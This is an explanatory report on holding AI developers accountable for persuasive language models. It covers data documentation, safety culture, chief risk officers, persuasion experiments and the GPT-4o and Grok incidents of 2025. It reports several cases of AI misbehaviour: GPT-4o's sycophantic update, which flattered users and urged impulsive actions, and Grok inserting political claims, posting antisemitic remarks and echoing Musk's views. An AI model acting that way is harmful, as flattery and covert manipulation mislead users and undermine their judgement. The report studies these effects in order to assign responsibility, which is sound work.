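# Holding AI developers accountable for persuasive language models: data documentation, safety culture and chief risk officers

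## Persuasive AI and the three measures proposed for its makers

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. People consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, about relationships, illness and work, and the answers can change their minds. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the research by Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), such systems already persuade as well as humans or better in areas including politics, marketing and public health. In discussing accountability, the survey names three measures for the companies that build the models. A company should document and justify the data it uses, have a safety culture in which staff take personal responsibility, and employ a chief risk officer (CRO), a senior executive who identifies, assesses and limits the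 company's risks. All three proposals come from a paper about AI catastrophes, where they were meant to address other problems.

### What counts as persuasion

AI persuasion is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that an AI system's output causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers disagree about whether persuasion requires intent. Rogiers and colleagues define it as intentional. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, accept that persuasion between people usually requires intent but drop the condition for AI, because a system may change a user's beliefs without its designers wanting it to. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check its conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, a belief Google had not wanted anyone to form. If persuasion requires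 intent, it is hard to say that anyone or anything persuaded him. The wider definition suits a discussion of accountability better, because under the narrow one a developer could dismiss most complaints by saying it had not intended the effect.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that most experiments treat persuasion as a short-term shift in attitude between surveys taken before and after a conversation. Communication researchers also count changes in behaviour and lasting changes in belief as persuasion. A company that tests only for the short-term shift could miss much of its product's effect over months of use.

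Manipulation is persuasion that works by deception, pressure or hidden influence and so bypasses a person's judgement. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

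El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the harm in the process of persuasion from the harm in its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if nothing bad follows. Honest argument can also lead to harm, as when a chatbot gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder. Harmful persuasion therefore includes all manipulation, plus any other persuasion that leaves people worse off. Companies have mostly written rules against bad outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm. The researchers think this works in clear cases but poorly in others, because advice to count calories may help one user and hurt another who is underweight.

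### How a model comes to persuade unasked

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, using example answers, ratings or rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques applied after the initial training. Finally, in deployment, a company puts the model into a product, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The company that deploys the model, called the operator, can be different from the one that trained it.

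Persuasion can enter at any of these points without anyone planning it. Burtell and Woodside report that when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, it replied that global warming is a hoax. They present this as the kind of misconception found in the human text from which such models learn. El-Sayed and colleagues note that in post-training, learning from human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it adjusts its answers to the user's view whether or not that view is correct. Product design matters too. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. According to an in-house study, it reached 23, against nine in text-message conversations between people. Long and intimate conversation builds the trust that persuasion draws on, even if nobody set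 out to change beliefs.

Two newer studies address the point more directly. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that further training on persuasive text about harmless topics could make a model more inclined to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones, without being asked to. Poungpeth (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models in everyday use and found persuasive techniques in virtually every conversation. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques were mostly appeals to logic and numbers, which are normal in rational persuasion, and counting techniques in the models' text does not show that users changed their minds. Emotional appeals were more common in conversations about mental health, which is probably the finding that should worry developers.

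### Who answers, and to whom

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A claim that somebody is accountable is incomplete unless it specifies who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. For example, a pharmacist answers to a licensing body for dispensing errors and can lose their licence. If no one could act on the pharmacist's reports, the reports might still be useful, but they would provide only transparency, not accountability.

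It is hard to say who should be accountable for a persuasive chatbot, for what, and to whom. Suppose one talks a patient out of taking a prescribed drug. The engineer who chose the training data might answer for it, or the person who wrote the guidelines for raters, the executive who approved the release, or the operator who wrote the system prompt. Each made a decision that seemed at the time to be about something else. It is also unclear whether they should answer for the harm itself or for the failure to test for it. They might have to explain themselves to a manager, the board of directors, a regulator or a court, which have very different powers to act.

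Measures inside a company can identify who is accountable for a persuasive model and provide the records needed to start an explanation. They are weaker at establishing who should hold the company to account, because a company that answers only to itself also gains when users stay longer or buy more.

### Where the three measures come from

Rogiers and colleagues changed the passage on accountability when they revised their survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. They now name the three measures in a single sentence and credit them to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). In the first version, from November 2024, they credited the same paper with "comprehensive impact assessments" and clear lines of responsibility, and did not mention the three measures. They called accountability a recurring theme in the literature but cited only this paper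 for it. The revised attribution is more accurate, since all three measures appear in the paper. However, Rogiers and colleagues do not argue in either version that measures designed for catastrophes would also work on persuasion.

Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety group catastrophic AI risks by source: malicious use, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. They give persuasive AI its own section under malicious use, where they worry that governments, companies or other groups will spread personalised disinformation or exploit people's trust in chatbots. Their remedies for malicious use include restricting access to dangerous systems, holding developers legally liable, and using technical methods to detect misuse such as disinformation campaigns. They also say there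 that developers should not withhold information about training data, but the reasons they give are algorithmic bias and copyright.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose data documentation as a separate measure in their chapter on competition. They want companies to be required to justify and report the sources of the data they use in training and deployment. The record for each dataset should cover its motivation, composition, collection process, uses and maintenance, a list taken from *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argue that decisions to use datasets with hateful content or personal data contribute to the frenzied pace of development and undermine accountability. They do not explain how documentation would slow development, but their neighbouring paragraph on regulation suggests that a common standard would keep companies from cutting corners to get ahead. If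 so, documentation would help mainly because it is mandatory, since a company that documents its data voluntarily takes on extra work while its rivals carry on as before.

The chapter on accidents, which opens with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, covers both safety culture and the chief risk officer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a strong safety culture as one whose members treat safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work. Its traits include committed leaders, staff who all take personal responsibility, and open discussion of risks without fear of retribution. They cite a report on the lessons of the Fukushima nuclear accident for this description.

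The proposal for a chief risk officer (CRO) draws on finance and medicine, where the post is reportedly commonplace. The CRO would assess and mitigate the risks of powerful systems and review decisions to train a model or widen its deployment. An internal audit team would work alongside the CRO and report directly to the board. The proposal also calls for clear ultimate responsibility for every decision, so that others can hold executives to account. This requirement comes closest, of everything in the three proposals, to accountability in the strict sense. Personal responsibility, by contrast, may be only a feeling of duty, with nobody in a position to ask for an explanation.

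One of the three authors, Thomas Woodside, also co-wrote *Artificial Influence*, published the same year and wholly about persuasion. The responses it covers are a ban on persuasive AI, clear identification of AI systems, work on truthful AI, and legal remedies. None of the three internal measures is among them. Rogiers and colleagues likewise discuss laws, disclosure that a text is AI-generated, bans on certain uses, and education for users. These responses act on the product, the law or the public, and raise different questions from measures that change how a developer runs itself.

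### What would have to happen for them to work on persuasion

The measures might still transfer to persuasion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI risks worsen one another and that broad interventions deserve more attention alongside narrowly targeted ones. A company that handles its risks well in general might also handle persuasion well. They also describe an accident fairly similar to this case. During a code cleanup, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward in a training run meant to produce helpful, uplifting text. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model began to write hate-filled and sexually explicit text. Better procedures might well have caught this organisational failure in post-training, which changed the text a model produced for people.

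A model that has become slightly more flattering is harder to notice than the flipped sign, which produced output that anyone could see was wrong. The model's answers look fine one at a time, and users may rate them higher than before. Manipulation can also be profitable, whereas a shuttle explosion is bad for everyone at the company that built the shuttle. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, in their discussion of corporate power, that companies may use AI to manipulate customers into spending more. A measure that helps people prevent outcomes none of them want may do little against harm that increases revenue.

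Each measure reduces harmful persuasion only if several other things also happen, so assessing it means checking the evidence for each of them. For documentation to work, somebody must know which data make a model more persuasive or more manipulative, and the record must be detailed enough to show that such data are present. The result in *Emergent Persuasion* suggests this is difficult, because the training examples were all on harmless topics and a reviewer looking for hateful or personal material would have passed them. Someone with the power to object must then read the record, and the company must change the data or the model in response.

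Safety culture can address persuasion only if staff first see persuasion as a safety problem. Engineers who think of accidents as stolen models or dangerous chemical recipes may not. Staff must then notice persuasion in their own work and feel able to report it, and managers must act on the report even when the fix makes the product less engaging.

A chief risk officer (CRO) needs the company to list persuasion as a risk, some way to measure it, and enough authority to delay a release. That authority can prove insufficient even when the CRO's warning is sound, as it does in a fictional cautionary story by Hendrycks and colleagues. Still, the CRO is the only one of the three measures for which they cite a study of effects, a 2022 article by Huashan Li and colleagues on how appointing CROs affects firms' risk and operational efficiency. A CRO could reduce a firm's own risk without reducing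 harm to its customers.

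## How training and deployment choices make a model more persuasive

To hold someone accountable for a persuasive model, a company has to know which of its decisions made the model persuasive. Experiments published since 2025 have identified many of the decisions that make models better at changing political opinions, and incidents at OpenAI and xAI in 2025 give some idea of how companies make such decisions. Most of the choices that matter come after pre-training, and several look like ordinary product work.

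### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular position, drawn from a politically balanced set of 707. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect of a model is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

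GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for pre-training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model with a hundred times the computing of the largest ones at the time would move opinion by about 3.2 points more than their 10.6. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained in a uniform way, but they found no reliable trend among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

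The August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved only 8.6 points. As far as outsiders can tell, the two versions are the same size and differ only in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. This may be the study's most important result for accountability, because OpenAI was presumably trying to build a better assistant, and an ordinary update also made the model more persuasive.

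### Training for persuasion on purpose

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive using two methods, both based on conversations from their first experiment. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The other method used a reward model, a model trained to score replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's belief, given everything said so far. At each turn the chat model drafted several replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The chat model wrote 12 drafts per turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third, according to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin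 and colleagues (2025).

Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models produce more consistent drafts, so choosing among them makes less difference.

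The two methods show how hard it is to detect persuasiveness by inspecting training data. Training on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no measurable effect, although that dataset looks like one a reviewer should block. The reward model increased persuasiveness without changing the chat model, so a reviewer who checked only the chat model's training data would have missed it. A datasheet, the structured record of a dataset, would help here only if the company also wrote one for the data behind its reward models and said what those models were for.

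### Instructions and personal data

A company can make a model more or less persuasive by changing its instructions, without any further training. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to use storytelling, appeal to the participant's moral values, or try "deep canvassing", a technique from doorstep campaigning. The model was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. That prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, a gain of 27%. The prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic one.

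Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models the participant's initial attitude and their reasons for it, and in some conditions added details such as age, gender and party. They tested personalisation through prompting, fine-tuning and reward modelling. On average, it added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no single method added more than one point. The researchers note that even small effects can matter across a large population. Still, a company that focused only on controlling personalisation would be addressing one of the weaker causes of political persuasion. These results, from nine-minute conversations with strangers, may also not apply to a chatbot that has stored months of a user's personal disclosures.

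### More claims, less accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than ten under other prompts. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

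Of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, 81% were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the others. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, which had not made models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by nearly five points.

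The evidence mostly suggests that the models did not persuade people by misleading them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. This makes it harder to assign responsibility, because a rule against instructing a model to deceive would not have covered the information prompt, which sounds like good practice but produced more false statements than the alternatives.

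Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across the conditions they tested.

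### Voters in real elections

The effects are smaller when people already have firm views. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Three rounds of messages moved preferences by roughly three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained after 41 days. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to ten points.

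These shifts are modest, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They also note that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A reviewer who read only the instructions would not have predicted this difference.

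Lin and colleagues reported that the chatbots persuaded people through polite, factual and personalised arguments. Vargiu and Nai, who had also refereed the paper, objected that the prompts had asked for exactly that, so the result might only show that models follow instructions. This objection weakens the evidence about strategy, but it also bears on a company's responsibility, because whoever writes the prompt largely chooses how the model persuades.

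### What the experiments of 2026 added

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer commercial models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the video. No chatbot refused the task in that experiment.

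The information prompt did not make every model more persuasive. In the first experiment, it slightly increased the effect of the other three models but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A company therefore has to test a prompt again after each model update, because its effect may change.

Models and prompts that are better at changing opinions are also not necessarily better at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and to give money to the organisations behind them. Conversations with the models raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across different models and prompts, the researchers found no correlation between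 how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The prompt that was best at getting signatures combined all the techniques, including emotional appeals and requests for gradually larger commitments.

A company that tests its models for persuasion by measuring attitudes could rank two versions in the wrong order if the harm it worries about is something users do, such as stopping a medicine or sending money. Signing the petitions took little effort or sacrifice, however, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for actions that take more.

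The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap was 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the model that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. AI also raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

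The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost at once. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is the most useful result for a developer because the length and speed of answers, which a product team would normally treat as matters of cost and convenience, accounted for around four points of persuasion.

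When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment. On this evidence, a single conversation does little lasting harm. The result could be quite different for someone who talks to the same chatbot every day, because each conversation might renew the effect before it fades.

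The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the model had lied. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the models. This is probably the best argument in this literature for placing responsibility inside the company, since users cannot be expected to complain about false claims they do not notice.

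In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part and instructed the models to persuade them. The experiments show how persuasive a model can be and what makes it more so, but they do not measure what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot for advice. The nearest evidence on that comes from cases in which a company changed a product and then had to explain the result.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

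In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Nobody measured how many people changed their beliefs or acted on its advice, but a product that encourages whatever people already feel could plausibly lead them to do both.

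OpenAI says that after fine-tuning a model on good example answers, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory, which is the information ChatGPT stores about a user.

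Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI's staff tested it alone, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably increased flattery too, and memory made it worse in some cases.

In the review that followed, the automated evaluations generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

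Some expert testers, who talk to each model at length, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

Accounts differ on whether staff warned OpenAI about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised a New York Times investigation which reported that the team responsible for the model's tone did find this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The investigation also reported that the version had won the A/B test because users returned more often, and that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under the head of ChatGPT.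 If that is correct, the responsible team gave OpenAI the right warning, and the failure lay in what the company chose to count as success. The problem of overruled staff extends well beyond this case.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while they prepared to restore the old version. The rollback began on Monday and took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

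OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates. The most significant promise was to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B tests looked good, which would give the testers' objections some force. But OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account and does not identify who decided to release the update or who would have the authority to block the next one.

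### How xAI changed Grok's political answers

The flattery case began in post-training, and a whole review process had to fail for it to happen. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changing a few lines of the system prompt was enough to make its chatbot Grok go wrong. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, and xAI staff can edit its system prompt.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok was ignoring sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee who had added an instruction to ignore these sources to the prompt, according to the news report *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

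A more serious case followed on 14 May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that the company did not say who had done it. Whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and inviting the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers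 around the clock.

These were sensible remedies for a rogue employee, but the company itself made the next change. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and had promised to fix it. xAI revised the published prompt over the weekend of 4 July. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Days later Grok was posting antisemitic remarks.

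xAI instead attributed the posts to an update to code outside the language model. It said the update, which was active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions and made Grok susceptible to copying extremist posts by users. One of the instructions it blamed was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer, could not find that sentence in xAI's published prompt history. Staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to automate publication.

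On 15 July xAI also disclosed that when users asked Grok 4, its newest model, for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). The company changed the prompt again and published it. xAI now instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. The prompt still allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

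Publication did make some outside scrutiny possible. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder reports, for example, that when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but gave a definite answer under the July prompt. The Times concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right overall.

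The Grok cases are better evidence of who controls a chatbot's answers than of how far those answers persuaded people, since the answers can change without changing anyone's beliefs. The cases also reveal a gap in the May remedies. Review and monitoring can stop an employee who acts alone, but the July prompt was official policy, in line with what the owner had publicly asked for. Checking such a change would require an internal reviewer with the authority to refuse the owner, or someone outside the company who could object.

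### The decisions and who makes them

AI companies seldom publish who makes which decisions, and job titles vary, so any assignment of roles is approximate. The developer makes the first two decisions below. If there is a separate operator, it normally writes the system prompt, sets answer length within the developer's limits, and decides what to tell the model about its users.

| Decision | Effect on persuasion | Who normally makes it |
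|---|---|---|
| Which data to train a reward model on, and what it should score | A reward model for persuasion added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones | Post-training researchers and their research lead |
| Which user feedback to reward, and with what weight | Thumbs-up data probably helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users | Post-training researchers, guided by the success measures that product executives set |
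| What the system prompt says | Asking for facts and evidence added 2.3 points on average in the largest study, but weakened GPT-4.1 in a later one; edits changed Grok's political answers | Product or model-behaviour staff, sometimes at the wish of senior executives |
| How long and how fast the answers are | Human length and speed removed about four points | Product managers and engineers |
| Which personal data the model can use | About 0.4 points in short political conversations; memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's flattery | Product managers, usually with advice from privacy lawyers |
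| Whether to release an update | OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite testers' doubts | A product executive or the company's leadership, after safety review |

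## What a record of training data contains

Two of the decisions that made models more persuasive were what data to train a reward model on and which user feedback to reward. A written record of training data could capture both. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the datasheet, a form of record that computer scientists devised to deal with biased datasets. Laws in the EU and California now require records that overlap with it.

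### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea of a datasheet from electronics. Manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small variation in one part can disrupt a whole system. Datasets had no equivalent, and the researchers worried about cases such as commercial software that identified the gender of lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but was wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

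The people who create a dataset fill in its datasheet. They should read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans, and answer each group of questions at the stage of work it concerns. There are seven groups:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, for what task, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each item represents, how many items there are, whether they carry labels, what errors they contain, and whether a reader could identify individuals.
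- Collection process: how and when the creators obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people concerned consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators removed, changed or added, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what the dataset has already served for, which tasks it is unsuitable for, and whether anything about how it was made could cause harm later.
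- Distribution: who outside the organisation will receive it, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who looks after it, how to reach them, and whether they will correct or update it.

Hendrycks and colleagues left distribution and the group on labelling out of their summary of this list. The omission of labelling matters for persuasion because a reward model learns from labels.

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions for about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies use them. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but teams tended to avoid answering it, so the researchers replaced it with factual questions on the same matters, spread through the other sections. A company that wants to record persuasion risks could likewise ask factual questions. Engineers would probably leave a box headed "manipulation"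 empty, but they can answer a question about who chose the preferred replies and on what instructions.

### Data statements, model cards and system cards

Several other documents have similar names but describe different things. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of language. A data statement records, for example, the native language or social background of the people who labelled the text. Google's data cards are similar to datasheets but lighter. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for suitable and unsuitable uses, limited to known uses because nobody can list every possible one.

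A model card describes a trained model's purpose, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a follow-up to the datasheet. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with major releases. These are much longer and report safety tests of the model together with the safeguards around it.

Someone investigating a harmful release would need both the system card and the datasheets, and would need to know which datasets went into which model. If a new model agreed with users' mistakes more often than the old one, the system card could report the change without explaining it. A datasheet could describe the feedback responsible, but it might contain no evidence that the model's behavior had changed.

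### Reflection, information and checking

A datasheet can make its author think, inform people who use the data later, and give outsiders something to check. Gebru and colleagues designed it mainly for the first two purposes. They oppose filling it in automatically, despite the convenience, because creators who answer by hand may notice a problem and change what they are doing. This benefit does not require anyone else to read the datasheet, but it depends on timing, so a datasheet that a junior employee writes the week before a release will not provide it.

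Later users need the record because they were not there when the data were collected. In a large company, the person who trains a reward model may never have met the person who designed the feedback buttons. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) includes such documentation in its catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, partly because it helps people learn a dataset's limits in advance and choose the right dataset.

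Datasheets are least suited to checking by outsiders, which is the function closest to accountability. Gebru and colleagues hope that policy makers and consumer advocates will find datasheets useful, but write that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. Outsiders can still check whether the answers are complete. *AI Data Development* (2025) offers a scoring scheme that gives a datasheet one point for a clearly stated purpose, none for a vague one and minus one if the purpose is missing, so a clear but false statement would earn a point.

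Checking whether an answer is true usually requires examining the data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, recall that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images. The public knows about it only because outsiders could look inside the dataset. The company may not know the answer either. After a two-year review of leading developers, the UK's data protection regulator found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. That is one of the more basic questions in a datasheet, and surely easier to answer than whether the data will make a model manipulative.

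The three functions also conflict. A note such as "users seem to prefer replies that agree with them, so use with care" would be useful to colleagues, but in a lawsuit it would be evidence that the company knew about the problem. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk. A company that expects to publish its datasheets, or to hand them to a court, has a reason to write blander ones.

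### A worked example

In this invented example, a company trains a reward model on 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each marked with the reply the user preferred. The table gives a short version of an honest datasheet for the dataset.

| Heading | Answer in the invented datasheet | Sign of a persuasion risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | To train a reward model that makes replies more helpful. The product team paid. | Hardly any. "Helpful" could mean correct or merely welcome. |
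| Composition | 100,000 pairs of replies in English, from 70,000 users. Each pair has one label: the reply the user preferred. No known errors. | Some. The label records only what users liked. |
| Collection process | For six weeks the app showed users two replies to their own question and asked which they preferred. Users agreed to this in the terms of service. Nobody checked the replies for accuracy. | Yes. Users judged replies about their own opinions and plans, before they could know how the advice would turn out. |
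| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Staff removed duplicates, names and all conversations about self-harm. They kept the raw data. | Some. The reward model learns nothing from conversations in which bad advice could do the most harm. |
| Uses | Suitable for reward models for general chat. Unsuitable for testing medical accuracy. | None, unless the author already knows of the problem and mentions it. |
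| Distribution | Internal only. | None. |
| Maintenance | The post-training team adds new pairs every month. | Slight. Later users will choose between replies that earlier users' choices have shaped. |

Nothing in this datasheet is false or evasive, but a reader who had never heard of sycophancy could approve it without recognising the signs of persuasion in the entries on labels and collection. The full version would be much longer, and many of its answers would concern consent, privacy and licences, which matter for other reasons but contain no signs of persuasion.

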